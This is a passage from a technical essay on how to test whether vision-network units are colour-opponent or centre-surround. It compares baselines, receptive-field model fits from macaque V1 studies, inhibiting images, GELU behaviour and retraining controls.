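The baseline is black, rather than the grey background physiologists often use, because mid-grey would make the test almost meaningless for units that compute weighted sums. Any two opposite hues in the test set add up to white. For example, orange is (1, 0.5, 0) and its opposite is (0, 0.5, 1). Mid-grey lies exactly halfway between them, so if one hue raises such a unit's pre-activation above its mid-grey level, the opposite hue lowers it by the same amount. Every such unit with any hue preference would then count as opponent. With black, a unit counts only if it adds some channels and subtracts others.

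A black baseline has a disadvantage, because every stimulus adds light to it. A unit with total weights of 1, 3 and 1 on red, green and blue never falls below its response to black, so it counts as non-opponent. Relative to mid-grey, which gives a response of 2.5, green excites the same unit (3) and red inhibits it (1). Both descriptions are correct, but "inhibited" means something different in each, so studies that use different baselines can disagree about the same unit.

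Harris and colleagues appear to have classified units by their output after the ReLU, since they suggest that unresponsive units probably output zero for every stimulus. This would hide inhibition in any unit that already outputs zero for black. Classifying units by the pre-activation, which they used to find each unit's most inhibiting hue, would avoid the problem.

They also chose not to set a tolerance (a minimum distance by which responses must cross the baseline) because units work on different scales, so a fixed margin could be trivial for one unit and enormous for another. Without a margin, however, a unit counts as opponent if a single hue takes it slightly below the baseline while all the others excite it strongly. Larger sets of images also give more chances for a response to cross the baseline. The gratings vary in three ways and the colours in only one, which may help explain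 why spatial opponency was generally more common than colour opponency.

A ratio would avoid the problem of scale. De (2020), in *The role of macaque V1 neurons in spatiochromatic processing and behavior*, uses one to measure how evenly a cell's receptive field is divided between excitation and inhibition. Adapted to hue, it would be

$$1 - \frac{|E - I|}{E + I}$$

where $E$ is the greatest rise above the baseline and $I$ the greatest fall below it. A unit with a rise of 10 and a fall of 8 scores 0.89. One with a rise of 10 and a fall of 0.01 scores 0.002, although the rule without a tolerance puts both in the same class.

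The hues also differ in brightness. Harris and colleagues (2019) call their colours equiluminant because they all have a lightness of 0.5 in the HSL system. But HSL lightness is the average of a colour's largest and smallest channel values, so red (1, 0, 0) and yellow (1, 1, 0) have the same lightness even though yellow has a second channel fully on. By the standard formula for display luminance, yellow is about 13 times as bright as blue.

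A unit that measures only the total light $t = R + G + B$ would therefore have a hue tuning curve with peaks at yellow, cyan and magenta. It would still be non-opponent, because more light always excites it. A unit in the second layer could pass the colour test on brightness alone. For example, a unit that computes $t - 3\max(0, t - 1)$, which takes only two first-layer units, gives 0 for black, 1 for red and −1 for yellow. It counts as colour-opponent although it cannot distinguish red from a grey with the same total. Adding uniform greys to the test would reveal this, because some greys would excite the unit and others would inhibit it.

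### Two colour directions in AlexNet

These complications matter less for units that respond linearly, meaning their responses to separate parts of an image add up. In *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Flachot and Gegenfurtner report that the colour units in AlexNet's first layer learned linear features. The units were broadly tuned to two directions in colour space, much like cells in the primate thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex.

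Broad tuning is what linearity predicts. If an experimenter arranges colours of equal strength in a circle around grey, a linear unit's response follows a cosine curve:

$$r(\varphi) = r_{\text{grey}} + A\cos(\varphi - \varphi_0)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the direction of a colour from grey, $\varphi_0$ is the unit's preferred direction and $A$ is the strength of its preference. The rise in response stays above half its peak over 120° of the circle, and the opposite colour inhibits the unit as much as the preferred colour excites it. Preference for one hue and inhibition by the opposite hue are therefore the same property, provided that grey is the baseline and the experimenter measures the pre-activation.

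Flachot and Gegenfurtner also found that the two directions are decorrelated, which makes the code efficient because the two signals share little information. Colour and black-and-white signals were largely separate in the early layers, which agrees with the division between AlexNet's branches. The average response to colour was lower in the higher layers.

Their later study recoloured photographs and found that early units preferred a wide range of hues. The results may differ because the 2018 finding concerns only AlexNet's first layer, or because the studies used different stimuli. Neither result shows how a unit's colours are arranged in space. But if a first-layer unit is linear, its response to any disc and ring can be calculated from its responses to the disc and the ring separately, so a few controlled images are enough to characterise it.

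### How physiologists tested roundness

Physiologists have long disagreed about the shape of double-opponent receptive fields in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual signals. According to De, early studies mostly used circular spots of light, described the results in words, and reported a round centre with a surround. Later studies used gratings. In *The Orientation Selectivity of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1*, Johnson, Hawken and Shapley (2008) found that most double-opponent cells prefer a particular orientation, even in patterns that vary only in colour. A cell with a perfectly round receptive field would respond equally to every orientation.

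The choice of stimulus seems to explain part of the disagreement. Yeh (2017), in *Spatial Receptive Field of Color-Responsive Neurons in Macaque V1*, mapped receptive fields with red-green gratings and with sparse noise (isolated spots). The study covered 206 units. The maps made with gratings were more elongated and had more separate regions than those made with spots. A network experiment that used only discs might likewise make units look rounder than they are.

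De and his supervisor, Gregory Horwitz, used random patterns to try to avoid favouring either shape. They showed awake macaques a 10 by 10 grid of squares whose colours changed randomly and independently at every screen refresh. For each cell, they averaged the patterns that came just before its spikes (electrical pulses). If a square tends to be greener than usual before a spike, green light there excites the cell. They then used singular value decomposition to separate the average into a set of colour weights and a map of the strength and sign of each position's contribution.

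De's dissertation describes three models of these maps. The difference of Gaussians is the formal version of a round centre-surround field. It subtracts a broad, round hill of sensitivity from a narrow one with the same midpoint:

$$f(x, y) = a_c\, e^{-d^2/\sigma_c^2} - a_s\, e^{-d^2/\sigma_s^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the midpoint, and $a$ and $\sigma$ set the height and width of the centre and the surround. In the asymmetric version, the surround has its own midpoint, so it can form a crescent on one side. The third model is the Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out towards the edges:

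$$f(x', y') = A\, e^{-(x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2)/2\sigma^2} \cos(2\pi y'/\lambda - \phi)$$

Here $x'$ runs along the stripes and $y'$ across them, $\lambda$ is the distance between neighbouring stripes of the same sign, and $\gamma$ sets how elongated the field is. The phase $\phi$ sets the position of the stripes. At 0°, a central stripe has a stripe of opposite sign on each side, and at 90°, two stripes of opposite sign lie side by side, as in a colour-contrast unit.

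The Gabor and asymmetric models each have eight adjustable parameters and the round model has six, so the round model is less flexible. To compare them fairly, De fitted each model to 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this five times, holding back a different portion each time. De scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and the held-back data.

De recorded 393 cells and analysed 204: 132 double-opponent cells and, for comparison, 72 simple cells, which respond to edges between light and dark. Of the double-opponent cells, 86 compared signals from the cones most sensitive to long and medium wavelengths, and 46 had substantial input from the short-wavelength cones.

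| Type of cell | Cells | Gabor against round model | Gabor against asymmetric model | Median elongation ($\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72 | Gabor better (p < 0.001) | Gabor better (p < 0.001) | 1.33 |
| Double-opponent, long against medium wavelengths | 86 | Gabor slightly better (p = 0.07) | No clear difference | 1.09 |
| Double-opponent, with short-wavelength input | 46 | Gabor better (p = 0.006) | No clear difference | 0.93 |

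The Gabor model gave the better fit for 139 of the 204 cells (68%). In a preprint on the same work, *Spatial receptive field structure of double-opponent cells in macaque V1*, De and Horwitz (2020) conclude that the result for most double-opponent cells is incompatible with the traditional centre-surround layout. The Gabor model's advantage was smaller for double-opponent cells than for simple cells, and in the largest group it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Some cells looked almost round. For one, the correlation was 0.91 with the round model and 0.90 with the Gabor.

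An elongation value near 1 means that the area to which the cell responds is about as long as it is wide. This is not evidence of a disc, because in the Gabor model opposite colours still lie in stripes within that area. The average phase in both double-opponent groups was 52°, which is between the phases for a central stripe and a side-by-side pair.

De's selection of cells may have removed some with round fields. The analysis left out 54 cells because their maps varied more at the coarsest scale than at any finer one, a pattern that a cell with a round field and a weak surround could produce. De repeated the main comparison with a stricter requirement, but including the omitted cells would better test whether round fields are rare. The grid was also coarse, so even a good fit to the round model could not distinguish a small disc from a small square.

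### Running the comparison on network units

The same experiment would be easier to run on a network. The experimenter shows a unit many grids of random colours and records its pre-activation $z$ at one position. If the values vary independently around mid-grey with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated weight on each value is

$$\hat{w}_p = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})\,x_{i,p}$$

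where $x_{i,p}$ is the departure from mid-grey of value $p$ in image $i$, $\bar{z}$ is the average pre-activation and $N$ is the number of images. The estimate plays the part of De's average of patterns before spikes. The experimenter then separates colour from position, fits the three models, and compares their predictions for new images.

For the first layer, this would only recover the filter, which is already available. From the second layer onwards, it would be more reliable than the method that made cell 2 look like a centre-surround unit, because it averages over many colourful images instead of describing small changes around a single black one. De had to discard 60 cells with noisy maps, and found that much of the error in the Gabor fits came from noise. A network always gives the same response to the same image, and using more images would reduce the error from random sampling as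 far as the experimenter liked. A program could also test every unit in a layer.

The method would still fail for some units. InceptionV1's units for a grey centre in a coloured surround respond less when the centre turns either red or cyan. These two effects cancel when averaged over random colours, so the estimated weights in the centre are near zero. De faced a similar problem with cells that respond to both a pattern and its reverse, and excluded 26 strongly nonlinear cells for this reason. Researchers testing networks should report how well the estimated weights predict a unit's response to new images, and fit models of shape only where the prediction is good.

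The method used by De and Horwitz (2022) could be used to study the other units. They divided each cell's receptive field into two parts, coloured them separately, and searched for colour combinations that produced the same response. If a cell adds weighted signals from the two parts, these combinations lie on a straight line when plotted, even if a threshold or ReLU then changes the total. Of the 98 cells they studied, 25 were double-opponent, and many of these combined signals from the two parts approximately linearly. Other cells with opposite preferences in different parts of their receptive fields did not.

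For a network unit, the two parts would be a disc of greenness $a$ and a surround of greenness $b$. The balanced unit computes $a - b$, so its response stays at 0.5 along the straight line $a = b + 0.5$. Another unit might respond separately to green in the disc and magenta in the surround, computing $\max(0, a) + \max(0, -b)$. Both units give 1 for a green disc on grey and 2 for a green disc on magenta. But in the second unit, green in the surround doesn't cancel green in the disc, so the line bends where the surround turns from grey to green. Beyond that point, the disc needs no further adjustment to keep the response at 0.5.

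The slope of a straight line also measures the strength of the surround. If the surround's greenness rises by 0.1, the disc's greenness must also rise by 0.1 to keep the balanced unit's response constant. The earlier lopsided unit, which feature visualisation could not distinguish from the balanced one, computes $0.95a - 0.05b$ when scaled down, so the disc's greenness must rise by only about 0.005, one nineteenth as much.

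Even if the round model clearly fits a network's unit best, the unit may not be circular. That result would rule out stripes and side-by-side colours, but a unit with a square centre might also fit the round model better than the striped one. Adding a fourth model with a square centre and surround would test directly whether the unit is round or square, provided that the random grid is fine enough to show the corners.

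## Evidence from inhibitory responses

A unit that compares a green centre with a magenta surround should respond less when the two colours are swapped. Researchers can search for the image that inhibits a unit most. A colour-reversed version of the exciting image would seem to confirm the comparison, but this depends on what "inhibited by green" means. Under Harris and colleagues' definition, green inhibits a unit if it pushes the response below a baseline. Green can also inhibit a unit by weakening its response to something else. The ReLU often removes the first effect before it reaches later layers, but it passes on the second.

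### What later layers receive

A unit with a weight of 1 on red, −1 on green and no bias computes $z = R - G$.

| Light in the window | $z$ | Output after the ReLU | Output without the green weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red and green (yellow) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Green alone gives a pre-activation of −1, but the unit outputs 0, as it does in the dark. The green weight changes the output only in the last row, where it cancels the excitation from red. Inhibition in this unit therefore affects the rest of the network only when something excites the unit at the same time.

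Training also exerts little control over how negative a pre-activation becomes. While $z$ is below zero, a small change in it leaves the output at zero, so the image contributes no gradient to the unit's weights. Whether an image produces −1 or −100 is a side effect of weights fitted to other images. Hamblin and colleagues similarly argue that networks do not learn negative weights in order to produce large negative values.

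In the conference abstract *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) report that slightly more than half the weights were negative in every ImageNet-trained network they examined. They object to accounts that build a rabbit detector only from detectors for legs, ears and eyes. They propose that inhibition makes such features selective, and support this with "virtual lesioning" experiments on inhibitory connections. Their "surround" appears to consist of competing features, which need not lie around anything in the image, so evidence for it is not evidence for colour centre-surround units.

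### A partner with the opposite signs

If a network needs to know about green as well as red, it can use another unit that computes $G - R$. Red then activates only the original unit, and green activates only its partner. A later unit that subtracts one output from the other recovers the full range, because

$$\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$$

In a pair of opposite units, the image that most inhibits one unit most excites the other, which passes information about that image to later layers. InceptionV1 contains such pairs, including a unit for green surrounded by purple and another for purple surrounded by green. But Olah and colleagues warn that naturally occurring families of units can lack a member. If one unit of a pair is missing, later layers may receive no information about its half of the colour axis, even if the image that inhibits the remaining unit looks clear.

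An active unit can raise or lower the network's score for a category. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each channel of ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the top category for each of 50,000 photographs. In early layers, channels that made large positive contributions at some positions also tended to make large negative ones at others. This tendency weakened with depth.

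Melander and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the early pattern of mixed signs. Edges and textures at neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, and contributions of both signs could remove that correlation, much as centre-surround processing does in the retina. This explanation is a conjecture. The study measures a channel's effect on the final output, which doesn't show that any channel has a centre-surround receptive field.

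### The most inhibiting images

Hamblin and colleagues compared the photographs that most excite and most inhibit features of InceptionV1. In the first layer, the inhibiting images were roughly the exciting ones with their colours reversed, for example with orange above black in one and black above orange in the other. In late layers such as mixed5a, the two sets had no obvious relationship.

The first-layer result follows from arithmetic. Let $x$ be an image with values between 0 and 1, and let $1 - x$ be its photographic negative. For any weighted sum,

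$$z(x) + z(1 - x) = 2b + \sum_p w_p$$

The right-hand side is the same for every image, so if an image gives the highest possible $z$, its negative must give the lowest, whatever the weights are. A reversed-colour image for a first-layer unit is therefore evidence only that the unit computes a weighted sum, which we already knew.

"Reversed" can also mean either that the colours swap places or that each is replaced by its photographic negative. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 on red and 0.5 on green in its top half, and the same weights with a minus sign in its bottom half. Orange above black gives 1.25. Black above orange gives −1.25, and so does the photographic negative, sky blue above white. A search through photographs will find whichever version the collection contains.

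Deeper units take weighted sums of earlier ReLU outputs, which are never negative. To lower such a unit's pre-activation, an image has to activate earlier units with negative weights and avoid activating those with positive weights. The features with negative weights need not be opposites of the preferred one. They are not opposites in the InceptionV1 circuit where inhibition comes mainly from units of similar hue. In the numerical example for that circuit, a spot 60° or 90° from the preferred hue gives −0.1, while a spot of the opposite hue gives 0. The black-and-white detectors have no opposite hue, and the image that inhibits them most would contain many colours.

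Hamblin and colleagues tested with 48 online participants whether people can work out what inhibits a feature from what excites it. They used 15 features from each of three layers: the first (conv2d0), a middle one (mixed4a) and a late one (mixed5a). In each trial:

1. Participants saw six photographs that strongly excited a feature.
2. They looked at nine new photographs: one that excited the feature even more, the one that inhibited it most, and seven distractors with moderate responses.
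3. They picked the most exciting photograph, then the most inhibiting one, and learned the correct answers.

Participants identified exciting images well in all three layers. They identified inhibiting images significantly better in the first layer than in the other two (p ≈ 0.00001). A random guess at the inhibiting image would be right one time in nine, or one in eight if the participant had already identified the exciting one.

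The features were directions in the layers' activity found by a clustering algorithm, not single units. The Circuits researchers listed colour centre-surround units only in layers that lie between the first two layers tested. The experiment shows that people lose the ability to guess a feature's opposite at some depth in the network, but it does not show whether they still have it in the layers that contain these units.

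### Images that excite and inhibit at once

Inhibition matters only when there is excitation to cancel, so Hamblin and colleagues propose studying maximally tense images instead, where strong excitation and strong inhibition cancel. Yellow light is such an image for the unit that computes $R - G$. Red contributes 1 and green contributes −1, so the total is zero, but without the negative weight the unit would wrongly respond.

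For a colour centre-surround unit, this idea points to a plain image. The balanced unit from the earlier examples subtracts the surround's greenness from the disc's, where green counts as 1, grey as 0 and magenta as −1.

| Image | Excitation | Inhibition | $z$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green disc on magenta | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Green disc on grey | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Green everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
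| Grey everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magenta disc on green | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The reversed disc in the last row inhibits the unit most, but later layers receive the same 0 as for plain grey. Uniform green excites the unit through the disc and inhibits it through the surround. Without the surround, the output would be 1. Here the surround stops the unit from responding to large areas of green.

In a real network, researchers have to estimate excitation and inhibition. Hamblin and colleagues multiply the output $h_i$ of each unit in an earlier layer by the gradient of $z$ with respect to that output. They then add up the positive and negative results separately:

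$$s_i = h_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial h_i}, \qquad E^{+} = \sum_i \max(0, s_i), \qquad E^{-} = \sum_i \max(0, -s_i)$$

If two earlier units have outputs of 2 and 3 and gradients of 1 and −0.5, their attributions are 2 and −1.5. Excitation is 2, inhibition is 1.5, and the difference, 0.5, approximates the unit's pre-activation. To check the approximation, Hamblin and colleagues compared the total attribution with the actual scores for 20 categories in several networks. The two agreed closely through most layers, but much less well when the calculation went back to the pixels. Batch normalisation also weakened the agreement, which limits how well the method works on the many later networks that use it.

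The researchers applied the method to a curve detector in mixed3b. Some tense photographs had a curve that excited the unit in one place and a curve that inhibited it in another. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same place through different channels, which was harder to interpret. To make both influences visible, they generated pictures that exaggerated each one separately. For a colour unit, positive attributions in the middle of a patch and negative ones around it would support the centre-surround reading.

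Hamblin and colleagues' example of unit 9 in mixed3b shows why tense images can change an interpretation. The unit's most inhibiting image suggests that coarse, blurry patterns inhibit it. It would be odd for a network to encode blur in negative activations, because the ReLU sets them to zero. From a set of 100,000 photographs, Hamblin and colleagues mapped the 10,000 with the largest attributions and examined the region where excitation and inhibition met. They concluded that inhibition keeps the unit's response to images in that region moderate.

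However, the method can miss a real comparison. In the simplified circuit that builds a centre-surround unit from four contrast units, each contrast unit subtracts outer green from inner green. In a uniform green field, all four contrast units output zero, so the centre-surround unit receives neither excitation nor inhibition. The gradient through the inactive ReLUs is also zero, so tracing it to earlier layers does not reveal the comparison. Because the subtraction happens one layer earlier, a uniform field produces no measurable tension in the centre-surround unit, even though the unit compares colours.

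### Inhibition that only cancels interference

Features can also oppose each other even when there is no meaningful comparison between them. A layer may represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. The features then have to share units and interfere with each other.

Suppose green spots activate one earlier unit, while animal fur activates both that unit and a neighbour. A later unit detects green spots by subtracting the neighbour's output from the first unit's. A green spot gives 1 and fur gives $1 - 1 = 0$, as it should. But fur now counts as a tense image for the green-spot unit. Someone who saw this image might conclude that the unit contrasts green spots with fur, when the negative weight only corrects for both activating the same earlier unit.

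Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. An exact solution needs 12 hidden units, two for each input. In networks with 12, each output received excitation from its own input and nothing from the others. In networks with 10, 8 or 6, the inputs had to share hidden units, and unrelated inputs excited and inhibited the same output simultaneously.

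They also trained networks on a task that requires inhibition. Each output had to be active when exactly one of two inputs was on (XOR). When both were on, a hidden unit that detected either input excited the output, and one that detected both inhibited it. This inhibition is real and useful, but its attributions have the same form as those caused by sharing.

Nobody knows the correct circuit for a full-sized network in advance, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of interference. If tension reflects a comparison specific to one unit, different units should have different tense images. For 20 random units in each layer of InceptionV1, they calculated

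$$U = \frac{\text{number of different images selected}}{\text{number of units} \times \text{images per unit}}$$

The score is 1 if no image appears twice, and 0.05 if all 20 units share the same images. It stayed near 1 in every layer for the images that excited the units most, but fell substantially in deeper layers for the images with the largest attributions. Some photographs ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features examined, although each showed a single obvious subject, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle. A photograph with one subject is unlikely to contain 15 separate features that all matter, so Hamblin and colleagues suspect superposition.

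This is less of a worry for early colour units. Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so theory predicts less of it among features as common as edges. As a simple control, a researcher can also test whether uniform green is tense for many units unrelated to colour. If it is, its tension for a supposed green centre-surround unit probably doesn't reflect a comparison between centre and surround.

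### Neurons that fire at rest

The low end of the response range carries more information in the brain than in a ReLU network, because many neurons fire even when nothing in particular is in view. If a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest and green lowers this to 5, the cells it connects to receive a clear change in signal. A ReLU unit that already outputs 0 cannot go lower, so further inhibition does not change its output.

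A positive bias can give a ReLU unit a baseline output similar to a neuron's resting firing rate. If the red-green unit computes $1 + R - G$, its output is 1 in the dark, 2 for red and 0 for green, so later layers receive a different signal for green than for darkness. Whether a reversed-colour image matters for later layers therefore depends partly on the unit's output for a neutral image, which is easy to measure.

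In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied the low end of neurons' response range in macaques and mice. They recorded responses to natural images and trained a network model, or "digital twin", to predict each neuron's responses. They analysed only neurons whose predicted responses to new images correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses.

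| Visual area | Animals | Neurons recorded | Neurons analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 2 | 453 | 443 |
| Macaque V4 (a higher visual area) | 2 | 394 | 205 |
| Mouse V1 | 8 across the three mouse areas | 598 | 561 |
| Mouse lateromedial area | as above | 350 | 325 |
| Mouse laterointermediate area | as above | 126 | 113 |

Using the twins, they searched 1.2 million photographs for those that would most excite or most suppress each macaque neuron. Some neurons were sparse, with few images exciting them and most leaving them near rest. Others had higher resting rates and responded in a graded way. For the graded neurons, the least activating images resembled each other far more than random images did, by a measure based on human judgements of similarity. This held for all 168 graded neurons in V4 and for 281 of the 315 in V1.

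The recordings supported the models. The test photograph that a model predicted would activate a graded neuron least usually lowered the neuron's response below its resting rate. For sparse neurons, predictions of the least activating photograph were little better than random. Karantzas and colleagues call the graded pattern dual-feature selectivity, because one set of features excites the neuron and a different set suppresses it.

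Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Tails*, reached a similar conclusion from 219 V4 neurons, which they compared directly with ResNet-50. They measured skewness, which is near 0 when responses spread evenly to both sides of the mean and near 2 when only a few images produce strong responses. The median was 0.87 for the V4 neurons and 2.06 for units in a middle layer of the network after the ReLU. Within the network, the median rose from 0.99 in an early layer to 4.43 in a late one. In V4, the images they selected as least preferred using their models suppressed firing below its level for a blank grey screen, so these images did more than fail to excite the neurons.

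In two of their experiments, people tried to predict which of two photographs would produce the larger response from a network unit, after seeing examples of exciting images, inhibiting images, both or neither. For models of V4 neurons, they predicted best after seeing both kinds. For ResNet-50 units, adding inhibiting images to exciting ones did not improve predictions, which fits the difficulty that Hamblin and colleagues' participants had in later layers.

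Small networks trained to imitate the ResNet-50 units did benefit from both kinds of image, even when the target was the response after the ReLU. Gondur and colleagues explain this using the example of a unit that detects dogs. A model trained only on images of dogs may learn to track breed or fur, and it needs images of cats and aeroplanes to learn what the unit does not respond to. Images at the low end of a ReLU unit's range therefore help to mark the boundary of its preference, even if they do not form a coherent "opposite".

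Neither study supports the idea that a unit's inhibiting image should normally be its exciting image reversed. Gondur and colleagues found that a V4 model neuron's preferences are little help in predicting what suppresses it. Karantzas and colleagues likewise saw no systematic opposition between exciting and inhibiting features, although they did not measure tuning for colour or shape separately. When they simulated an ideal simple cell, the images that activated it least were its preferred pattern shifted so that light and dark swapped places. This is the counterpart of colour reversal in a first-layer unit, and both result from nearly linear computation.

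The cortical evidence is a limited guide to colour units. The macaque V1 images were greyscale, so they provide no evidence about colour in V1. Many of the results rely on model predictions, and nearly half the V4 neurons did not meet the standard for analysis.

### Networks with smoother nonlinearities

Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. *The Sign Code* (2026) groups these functions with the ReLU but notes a difference: *The Sign Code* describes the smooth versions as weakening negative values while keeping their sign. GELU multiplies the pre-activation by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than $z$:

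$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$$

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 |

With GELU, the red-green unit would output −0.159 for green alone, so later layers could distinguish green from darkness. This signal is about a fifth as strong as the one for red, and it does not keep growing as the input becomes more negative. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that both GELU and SiLU reach a minimum below zero and then return towards zero for strongly negative inputs.

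GELU's output is lowest when the pre-activation is near −0.75 and rises back towards zero below that, so an image that drives the pre-activation to −3 changes the output less than one that drives it to −0.5. The image that minimises the pre-activation can therefore have almost no effect on later layers, while a milder one has the greatest inhibitory effect. Studies of networks that use GELU need to state whether they minimised the pre-activation or the output.

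Trained networks can use these small negative outputs. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) set negative pre-activations to zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer of three language models, choosing the neurons whose pre-activations departed most from a bell curve. This sharply reduced accuracy on grammar tests, while the same change to randomly chosen neurons did much less damage. The experiment did not test whether colour units in vision networks use their negative range in this way, but it would be wrong to assume that they cannot in a network with GELU.

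### When a reversed-colour image supports a comparison

A unit may be excited most by a green disc on magenta and inhibited most by a magenta disc on green. In the first layer, this reversal is automatic, so the inhibiting image adds no evidence beyond the exciting one. In a deeper layer it is not automatic, so it can rule out some alternatives. One is the unit described earlier, which responds separately to green in the disc and magenta in the surround and adds the two responses. Its pre-activation is 0 for both the reversed image and grey. If the reversed image lowers a unit's pre-activation well below its value for grey, the unit must be doing something else.

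That still does not rule out a unit that responds only to the centre, since the magenta disc alone would inhibit it. A grey disc on a green surround distinguishes the two, because it lowers the balanced unit to −1 but leaves the centre-only unit at 0. The lopsided unit falls only to −0.05 because its surround, though real, is very weak. To test whether the inhibition reaches later layers, the experimenter can then make the disc green and check whether the output is lower on a green surround than on a grey one.

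A pair of synthetic images, one that excites a unit and one that inhibits it, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same method made both. From the same starting image, the first plain gradient step that lowers the unit's pre-activation is the exact reverse of the one that raises it. If the Fourier coding adds a false magenta ring around a green disc, it will also add a false green ring around a magenta disc. Photographs avoid this problem, but a purple flower among leaves might inhibit a unit because of the flower, the leaves or both.

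The absence of a reversed image is not strong evidence against a comparison either. In the simplified circuit, a magenta disc on green leaves all four contrast units silent. The final unit only adds up their outputs, so its output is 0, the lowest it can reach. It still responds to green only where the surround differs. A deeper unit that is inhibited by similar hues might be inhibited most by a yellow-green disc and still compare the disc's colour with its surroundings.

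None of these tests concerns roundness, since a square in the reversed colours would inhibit a unit with a square centre most.

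## Evidence from altered training

Testing a unit with photographs and drawn stimuli can show what it prefers, but not why. Researchers can investigate the cause by changing the network's training and examining the resulting units. If the training photographs are changed, a colour preference learned from them should change too, while one that comes from the RGB coding of the input or the network's design should remain.

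| Change | A preference due to the colour coding | A preference learned from the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No training | Already present | Absent |
| Turn the hues of all training photographs by 90° | Stays at the extremes of the coding | Turns by 90° |
| Supply the photographs in another colour coding | Moves to the extremes of the new coding | Stays at the same hue |

Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings to make comparisons of this kind, then repeated the opponency tests that use a black image as the baseline. Most settings used the small Retina-Net design and changed only the images.

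### Networks with random weights

Before any training, no unit in these networks was opponent for either gratings or hues, and most were non-opponent. Harris and colleagues had set the initial weights with the Xavier method, which draws them at random around zero on a scale suited to the layer's size. They concluded that training produces all the opponency in their networks.

However, the test may have been unable to give any other result. If every bias starts at zero, as is common, a black image produces a pre-activation of zero in the first layer. The ReLU then outputs zero, as does every later layer, so the baseline is zero throughout the network. Because a ReLU's output cannot be negative, no image can push a unit below that baseline, and no unit can count as opponent under the rule, whatever its weights are.

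Random weights alone should produce many opponent units. In the first layer, a unit's pre-activation is colour-opponent if its total weights on red, green and blue include both a positive and a negative number. Each random total is equally likely to be positive or negative, so all three have the same sign in a quarter of units, and the other three quarters should be opponent. In the second layer, a similar calculation for just red and cyan gives pre-activations of opposite sign in about 40% of units. These figures are calculated rather than taken from a published experiment, but they make a count of zero opponent units hard to explain unless the test concealed the inhibition.

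The public code supports one part of this explanation, because the program Harris, Mihai and Hare used to plot their spatial counts reads its data from layers labelled as ReLU outputs. The other part is uncertain because they do not report the initial biases, and PyTorch, the software library they used, gives convolutional layers small random biases by default. The zero baseline is therefore only a possible flaw in the control. Repeating the test on pre-activations would settle whether it is a real one.

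As a second control, Harris and colleagues drew each layer's weights from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the filters at that depth in a trained network. Some units were opponent, but the layers did not differ from one another as they do after training. Some units were also unresponsive, unlike any in the trained networks. Harris and colleagues infer that simple statistics of the weights explain some opponency, but that the division of cell types between layers requires training.

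If the test used ReLU outputs, the second control must have had some non-zero biases, because a unit can count as opponent only if its output for black is above zero, and that requires a non-zero bias somewhere in the network. If the biases in the first control were all zero, the two sets of networks differed in their biases as well as their weights, and comparing them does not isolate the effect of the weights.

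The possible flaw does not affect the finding that untrained units respond most strongly to the extremes of the RGB coding. That finding depends on which hue gives the highest or lowest response, and Harris and colleagues used the pre-activation to find the lowest.

### Turning the hues and changing the coding

Training reduces the number of units that favour red, yellow, cyan and blue, and increases the number that favour green and magenta. All six hues are extremes of the RGB coding, but some units develop preferences for orange-red and cyan-blue, which are not extremes.

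To find out which of these preferences come from the photographs, Harris and colleagues added 90° to the hue of every pixel and trained new networks on the results. An orange fruit became green, for example, and a blue sky became a purplish red. The two kinds of preference behaved differently:

- The most common preferences were again for RGB extremes, but for those closest to where a 90° turn would have put the original peaks.
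- The orange-red peak moved by exactly 90°, to green.

Turning the hues by 120° could not show whether a preference came from the photographs or from the coding, because it only relabels the channels. Red values become green, green values become blue and blue values become red. A network could compensate by relabelling its first-layer weights in the same way, and every preference would then turn by 120° whatever its source. A turn of 90° takes green from 120° to 210°, halfway between the extremes cyan and blue. A preference tied to the photographs can stay at 210°, while one tied to the channels has to move towards one of those extremes.

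The common preferences therefore depend on both the coding, which limits them to a few hues, and the training photographs, which influence which of those hues become common. The orange-red preference follows the photographs much more closely. However, a single hue rotation is a limited test, because the new peak lies at or near pure green, which the coding also favours. Training on images rotated by several different hue angles would be more convincing, since a learned preference should shift by the same angle as the images, while one tied to the channels should jump from one channel extreme to the next.

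Changing the colour coding from RGB to CIELAB provides a separate check. CIELAB describes a colour by its lightness and its positions between green and red and between blue and yellow. In untrained networks given CIELAB images, units preferred the extremes of the new coding, as the coding explanation predicts. After training, most units had their strongest or weakest response to green or blue, rather than to green or magenta as in the RGB networks. But some again preferred orange-red or a hue between cyan and blue. Harris and colleagues conclude that these last preferences come from the data, not the colour space.

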